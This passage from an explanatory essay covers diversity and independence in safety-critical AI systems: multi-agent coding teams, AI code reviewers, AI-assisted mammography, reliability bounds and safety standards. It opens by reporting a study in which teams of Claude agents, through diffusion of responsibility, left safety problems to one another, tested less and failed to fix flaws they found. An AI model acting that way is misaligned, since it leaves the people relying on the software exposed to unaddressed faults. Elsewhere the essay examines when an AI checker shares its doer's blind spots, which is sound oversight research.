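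The researchers attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The manager had split the program into eight parts, and the coders tended to stay within their own. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem if they found it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. Another Claude model identified the behaviours from the agents' transcripts, so this figure depends on that model's accuracy.

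Neither adding reviewers nor adding a group chat consistently brought teams back to the level of a single agent. The researchers tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to look for safety problems in the system as a whole.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work and made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file. Adding a safety lead made the teams test more and fix more of the problems they found. The specification alone didn't increase testing, but it seems to have made the coders more cautious within their own parts of the program.

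The gap varied with the task. When the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, teams running on Mythos Preview scored only 3 points below single agents, while teams running on the other models scored 12 to 17 points below. A developer therefore can't assume that a team that behaves well on one task will behave well on another. All the experiments used Claude models, so teams that mix models from different developers might behave differently.

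## How can engineers create independence and show that they have it?

Engineers can easily make two channels differ by buying the second model from another company, but the channels can still share most of their weaknesses. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, defines an independent reviewer as one that is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two companies could meet all three conditions and still license the same language model. Ghanem therefore argues that engineers have to measure independence for each pair of components and can't infer it from an organisation chart.

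### What each change leaves shared

Ghanem lists six things that two AI components can have in common:

- **Training data**, such as the same public code or images.
- **Model lineage**, such as the same pretrained base.
- **Training procedure and vendor**, including the tests the vendor uses.
- **Tools and context**, such as the same instructions or the same retrieved documents.
- **Method of checking**, which can be a trained model, a fixed rule or a formal proof.
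- **Standard of comparison**, which can be the model's own expectation, a written specification or what people actually need.

Using a model from a different vendor changes the training procedure and sometimes the lineage, but vendors often train on the same public data. Ghanem cites a study of about 331,000 programs written by nine language models. At least 62 percent of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same coding errors.

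Ghanem's list is for software, so it leaves out sensors. The table below adds them and puts the options in rough order, starting with those that usually leave the most in common:

| Change to the second channel | What then differs | What often stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Another vendor | training procedure | public training data, sometimes the base model |
| Another base model | learned features, often the architecture | much of the training data, the camera |
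| Other training data | gaps and labelling errors | the camera, objects that are rare everywhere |
| Another physical principle | the light and weather that cause trouble | the map, the planner, the worst weather |
| A fixed rule, such as a compiler or a braking formula | no mistakes learned from data | the input, the specification |
| A person who judges before seeing the machine's answer | training, and the freedom to question the specification | the information on the screen, inputs that are hard for everyone |

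The order can change with the task, because a fixed rule that tests the wrong property is less useful than a second model that detects real mistakes. A change can also achieve less than it seems to. If a company trains its lidar detector on labels from its camera detector, the lidar detector may learn to ignore the objects that the camera detector misses.

Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest dividing the work by type of situation. They tried this on a small radio-controlled car. One model classified the track as straight or corner, and a model specialised for that type of track then steered. In early tests, this worked much better than a single model, but the first model sometimes selected the wrong specialist. The specialists didn't back each other up, so the model that selected between them was a single point of failure.

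Most of these changes still have the versions share a specification, and specification faults tend to survive testing. In a German experiment on reactor software, which Bishop reviews, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, but so did 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. In another project, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs to shut down a reactor. When the researchers compared the finished programs, every fault they found came from something missing or ambiguous in the requirements.

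More formal notation reduced such faults. Sending every correction of the specification to all the teams and checking that they had acted on it also helped. This contact makes the teams slightly less separate, but it removes a fault that all of them might otherwise build in.

### People who have seen the answer

A person can be a good second channel for an AI system, because people learn differently and from different experience. The best evidence that the combination works comes from breast cancer screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In the standard arm, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other arm, AI software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, two read those scoring 10, and the radiologists could use the software's output while reading.

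Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 that screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer in both groups. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

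The trial shows that one radiologist with AI can replace two radiologists for most mammograms, but not that the software and the radiologist make independent mistakes. Norwegian data suggest that they don't. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the software gave its top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5 percent of those diagnosed between screenings. Some of the cancers diagnosed between screenings were probably too small to see at screening, which would make them hard for any reader to detect.

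Showing radiologists the software's results first can make them miss more of the cancers that the software misses. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cancers, the software misses 100 and a radiologist working alone misses 200. If her misses are independent of the software's, she finds 80 of the 100 cancers it missed. Now suppose she sees the software's results first. She looks harder where it has marked something and misses only 5 percent of the 900 marked cancers, but she relaxes where it has marked nothing and misses half of the other 100. Her total misses fall from 200 to 95, but she now finds only 50 of the cancers the software missed, instead of 80.

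If either the radiologist or the software could send a woman for further review, together they would miss 20 cancers when the radiologist reads the mammogram without seeing the software's verdict, and 50 when the radiologist sees the verdict first. This rule would also send more women without cancer for review. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD used a version of it. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result, and any mammogram that the software scored above a set threshold went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than two radiologists alone.

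Ghanem expects the same effect when people review code, and cites experiments that support parts of the argument. In one, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without, but were more likely to believe it was secure. In others, people relied less on a machine's answer if they had to form their own judgment first. Nobody has measured how much judging first changes the coincident-failure ratio between a person and a model.

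Ghanem recommends recording the reviewer's judgment before revealing the machine's. Reviewers should also practise without the machine and regularly receive work with planted faults, since people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. A simple warning sign is a reviewer who never overrules a machine known to make mistakes.

### Planting faults

Planted faults can also show whether an automatic checker shares the doer's blind spots. Ghanem proposes comparing how often the checker misses faults that have nothing to do with the doer with how often it misses the doer's own. For a model that writes code and another that reviews it, the test could work like this:

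1. Experts examine a random sample of the first model's programs and record the errors, without using the reviewing model.
2. Someone else plants errors of the same kinds in correct programs, without using the first model.
3. The reviewing model checks both sets, mixed with programs that have no errors.
4. The engineers divide its miss rate on the first model's own errors by its miss rate on the planted ones.

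Suppose the reviewer misses 10 of 1,000 planted errors (1 percent) and 60 of 200 errors that the first model made (30 percent). The coincident-failure ratio is then 30. If the first model makes an error in 2 percent of its programs, an engineer who tested the reviewer only on planted errors would expect 2 faulty programs in 10,000 to get past it, when the true number is 60.

With these sample sizes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 16 to 58. If the reviewer had missed 1 of only 100 planted errors, the ratio would still be 30, but the interval would run from about 4 to more than 200. Because a good checker misses few planted errors, engineers have to plant many to measure its miss rate precisely.

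To measure the checker's miss rate, experts have to find the doer's errors without the checker's help. If the engineers count only errors the checker caught, the measured miss rate will be zero however bad the checker is.

A ratio of 30 also doesn't prove that the two models share a blind spot, because the planted errors may be easier to find. Engineers can test this by giving both sets of errors to an unrelated checker. If that checker also misses 1 percent of the planted errors and about 30 percent of the doer's own errors, the doer's errors are probably hard for any checker to find. If it misses only 1 percent of each set, the original two models probably do share a blind spot.

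Ghanem recommends calculating a separate ratio for each kind of error, because a checker might be independent of the doer on memory errors but not on mistakes about who may access a file. Engineers should also repeat the test whenever either model changes, and keep the test set secret so that nobody can tune a model to it.

Bishop describes an earlier experiment in which researchers modified the reactor programs so that they could switch individual faults on and off, then measured how often each pair of faults caused failures on the same input. Some pairs coincided far more often than they would have if the faults were independent, and others far less. In some pairs, one program's fault always produced a wrong 1 and the other's always produced a wrong 0. The two programs never failed together in these cases because the correct output can't be both 0 and 1.

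Some unrelated faults caused failures on the same inputs because of how the programs combined their calculations. Suppose a reactor must shut down if any of several conditions is true. A program that wrongly calculates one condition as false still gives the right answer if another condition is true. Such mistakes in two programs are therefore hidden on the same inputs and can cause failures only on the rest. If only 1 percent of inputs expose the mistakes, two mistakes that are otherwise independent have a coincident-failure ratio of 100. Comparing the programs' intermediate results as well as their final answers would reveal more of these mistakes.

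### Misleading measures of dependence

A low correlation between two channels' failures doesn't always mean that one is a good backup for the other. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that phi, the correlation between two failure records, can rank designs in the wrong order if the components fail at different rates, as it did in their own experiments with pairs of agents.

Suppose a main channel fails on 1 percent of inputs, and engineers have to choose between two backups:

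| | Backup X | Backup Y |
|---|---|---|
| Backup fails | 1% | 20% |
| Main channel and backup both fail | 0.3% | 1% |
| Phi | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Coincident-failure ratio | 30 | 5 |
| Main channel's failures that the backup covers | 70% | none |

Y is useless because it fails every time the main channel does, yet it looks more independent by both phi and the coincident-failure ratio. Its phi is low because it also fails on many other inputs. When one channel fails on 1 percent of inputs and the other on 20 percent, phi can't be higher than 0.20 and the ratio can't be higher than 5, even if the overlap is as large as possible.

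An odds ratio would rank these two backups correctly. But to choose a backup, engineers mainly need to know how often both channels fail together, which is 0.3 percent with X and 1 percent with Y. Phi and the coincident-failure ratio are more useful for finding out why the channels fail together that often.

### What can be claimed without independence

If two channels each fail once in 1,000 inputs and nobody knows how their failures overlap, they may fail together anywhere from never to once in 1,000. They never fail together if they always fail on different inputs, and they fail together once in 1,000 if they always fail on the same ones. In general,

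max(0, p_A + p_B − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p_A, p_B)

In the worst case, a majority vote among three channels is wrong more often than a single channel. If each channel fails on 1 input in 1,000, and each failure coincides with a failure of exactly one other channel, the vote can be wrong on 1.5 inputs in 1,000.

The range of possible failure probabilities can be very wide for systems with very reliable channels. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the example of three programs that run once a second and each fail once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, the chance that a vote fails during an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If engineers can't assume independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

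Measuring joint failures narrows the range of possible joint failure rates. Suppose engineers run the two channels on a million representative inputs. Each fails about 1,000 times, and they fail together 10 times. With 95 percent confidence, the joint failure rate is then between about 5 and 18 in a million. Before the test, they could say only that it was between 0 and 1,000 in a million. If the test had found no joint failures, they could have claimed with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below about 3 in a million.

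To work out how often a majority vote among three channels is wrong, engineers need to count how often all three fail together, as well as how often each pair does. Suppose each pair fails together on 10 inputs in a million. The vote is wrong on 10 inputs in a million if all three channels fail on those same 10, and on 30 if all three never fail at once.

Bhardwaj and colleagues turned this approach into a general method for a chain of AI agents in which every step has to succeed. Their program calculates the lowest reliability possible under any pattern of joint failure that fits the measurements, allowing for sampling error. On data from a four-step chain, the guaranteed minimum reliability was about 25 percent with ten measured quantities. Adding four more raised it to 41 percent without any new assumption about how the failures were related.

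Engineers can instead assume a standard mathematical form for the dependence and fit it to the data. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that this can give a false guarantee. If the assumed form is wrong, more data can narrow the stated range around a wrong value until it excludes the true one.

### One failure in a billion hours

Measuring joint failures is practical for rates of one in 10,000 or one in a million inputs. But it can't show that a new system will meet the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If a system fails at random at exactly that rate, it has a 5 percent chance of running for 3 billion hours without a failure. So 95 percent confidence from testing alone requires 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the system, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running day and night.

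Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the limit another way. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50 percent chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure and a 10 percent chance that it will run for another 9,000. Engineers would need to observe a billion hours without failure before they could expect a 50 percent chance of a billion more.

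Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem, because testing tends to find the most frequent ones first. In one command-and-control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a fault can also introduce a new one, and so can retraining a neural network, even if its average accuracy improves.

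A good track record adds only limited confidence in a development method. If the method has succeeded in all of n similar projects, and the observer again started with no opinion, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next project still has a 1 in 12 chance of failure.

Testing a two-channel system may not show whether the channels fail independently, because joint failures can be too rare to appear in a test, as with Mobileye's two channels. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together about once in 10 billion hours if they were independent. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would have a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failures.

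Fast computers can now simulate far more hours than engineers could test in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that this helps, but point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the test program can recognise a wrong answer. A large fleet also collects hours quickly, but a million cars driving an hour a day would still need about eight years to reach 3 billion hours. People would be riding in them throughout that time, and the company would probably have replaced the software many times.

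### A channel that may be perfect

A second channel can support a stronger claim if it is simple enough that it might have no design faults. The idea grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, in the early 1990s. The plant had two systems, either of which could shut down the reactor. The main one had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody expected it to be free of faults. It was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup was much simpler and did not depend on software.

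Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out what such a pair allows engineers to claim. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel, B, has any fault that could ever make it fail. Then

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

In the proof, the pair never fails if B is perfect, and the worst case for an imperfect B is that it fails every time A does. The pair's failure rate is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. Engineers can calculate this by multiplying the two probabilities, because B either has a fault or doesn't, whatever demand arrives. Given p_A and p_B, a failure of A on one demand provides no information about whether B has a fault. With two ordinary channels, engineers would also need to know the covariance, because some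 demands are hard for both.

p_B is the probability that B is flawed, not the fraction of demands on which it fails. If p_B is 1 in 100, there is a 99 percent chance that B never fails and a 1 percent chance that it is flawed. In the worst case, a flawed B adds no protection beyond what A provides. If a carmaker puts the same checker in every car, there is a 1 percent chance that the whole fleet has a flawed one.

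The two channels can also share a problem, such as a wrong safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for the probability of such a common cause, and assume that the pair then always fails:

P(both fail) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

For a well-designed pair, they consider plausible values to be 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for p_A and 1 in 100 for p_B. These give 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 failure in 50,000 demands. Making A ten times more reliable improves this only to about 1 in 91,000, because C then accounts for most of the risk.

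An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 had a common-cause problem of this kind. Two engines stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two fuel computers, and the one judged healthier was in charge. A fault prevented that computer from sending commands to the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to a mistaken idea of how to judge a fuel computer's health. Proving that each program met its own requirements would not have helped.

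The argument for a possibly perfect channel therefore has several conditions:

- Either channel can make the system safe without the other, and they share almost no equipment.
- B is simple enough for engineers to test and analyse thoroughly, preferably with a formal proof.
- "Perfect" refers to the real safety requirement. A proof that B matches a wrong specification isn't enough.
- B has never failed in its final tests. A single failure disproves perfection, and the engineers have to replace it and start again.
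- B doesn't raise too many false alarms, since either channel can trigger a shutdown.

Engineers also don't know p_A and p_B exactly, and their confidence in one may be linked to their confidence in the other. If A fails in testing because someone misunderstood the requirements, they should also become less confident in B. A later result lets engineers avoid estimating this link by multiplying the upper bounds they claim for p_A and p_B and adding their doubts about each. If they are 95 percent confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90 percent confident that p_B is too, they can be at least 85 percent confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands, though up to 15 percent doubt is a lot for such a strong claim.

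No amount of testing can distinguish a perfect channel from one that would fail once in a trillion demands. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, therefore extended the argument to "quasi-perfect" channels, whose failure rate is no higher than some tiny number ε. If p_B is now the probability that B isn't quasi-perfect, the limit becomes

P(both fail) ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

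With ε at one in a million and the earlier values for p_A and p_B, this is about 1.1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 for the original formula without C.

A large neural network can be channel A in this argument but not channel B, since nobody can plausibly claim that it will never fail. In a self-driving car, B might be a simple lidar checker like the one in Perception Simplex. But the claim of perfection has to cover the whole channel, including the lidar and the brakes, so engineers would need another argument to cover fog and pedestrians who step into the road.

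### What safety standards require

Most safety standards specify how engineers should work, with stricter methods for more dangerous functions. Littlewood and Strigini objected that following good practice is evidence that a program may have no faults, which is different from evidence of a particular failure rate. They called it astonishing that users of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, still disagreed in 2011 about what following its recommended practices proves.

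ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers faults in the electronics and software of road vehicles. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers may split a D requirement between two components, for example as two B requirements, if the components are sufficiently independent. Independence requires that neither component can make the other fail and that no single cause can make both fail in a way that violates the original requirement. Engineers have to look for links that could cause such failures, including shared power supplies, shared inputs and identical software. Under the standard, duplicating the same component is generally not enough. If the components aren't independent, both have to meet the original D requirement.

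ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, like the ones in the Tempe crash. Developers have to search for conditions that can trigger dangerous behaviour, such as glare, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, builds on both standards to address AI in road vehicles, including training data and safety arguments. It is a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement than a full international standard.

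UL 4600 is a US standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its third edition, from 2023, requires a structured argument from the developer, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. The argument has to address redundancy and common causes of failure, but the developer chooses and defends most of the numerical targets.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. In November 2025, EASA proposed a first set of regulatory material on trustworthy AI. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, have been developing a joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft.

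None of these documents appears to set a numerical test of independence for trained models, such as a maximum coincident-failure ratio. A developer could therefore argue that two detectors are independent because they have different suppliers, sensors and code, without reporting how often both miss the same pedestrian. An assessor can still ask for that figure, with its confidence interval, and for separate figures for night, rain and fog.
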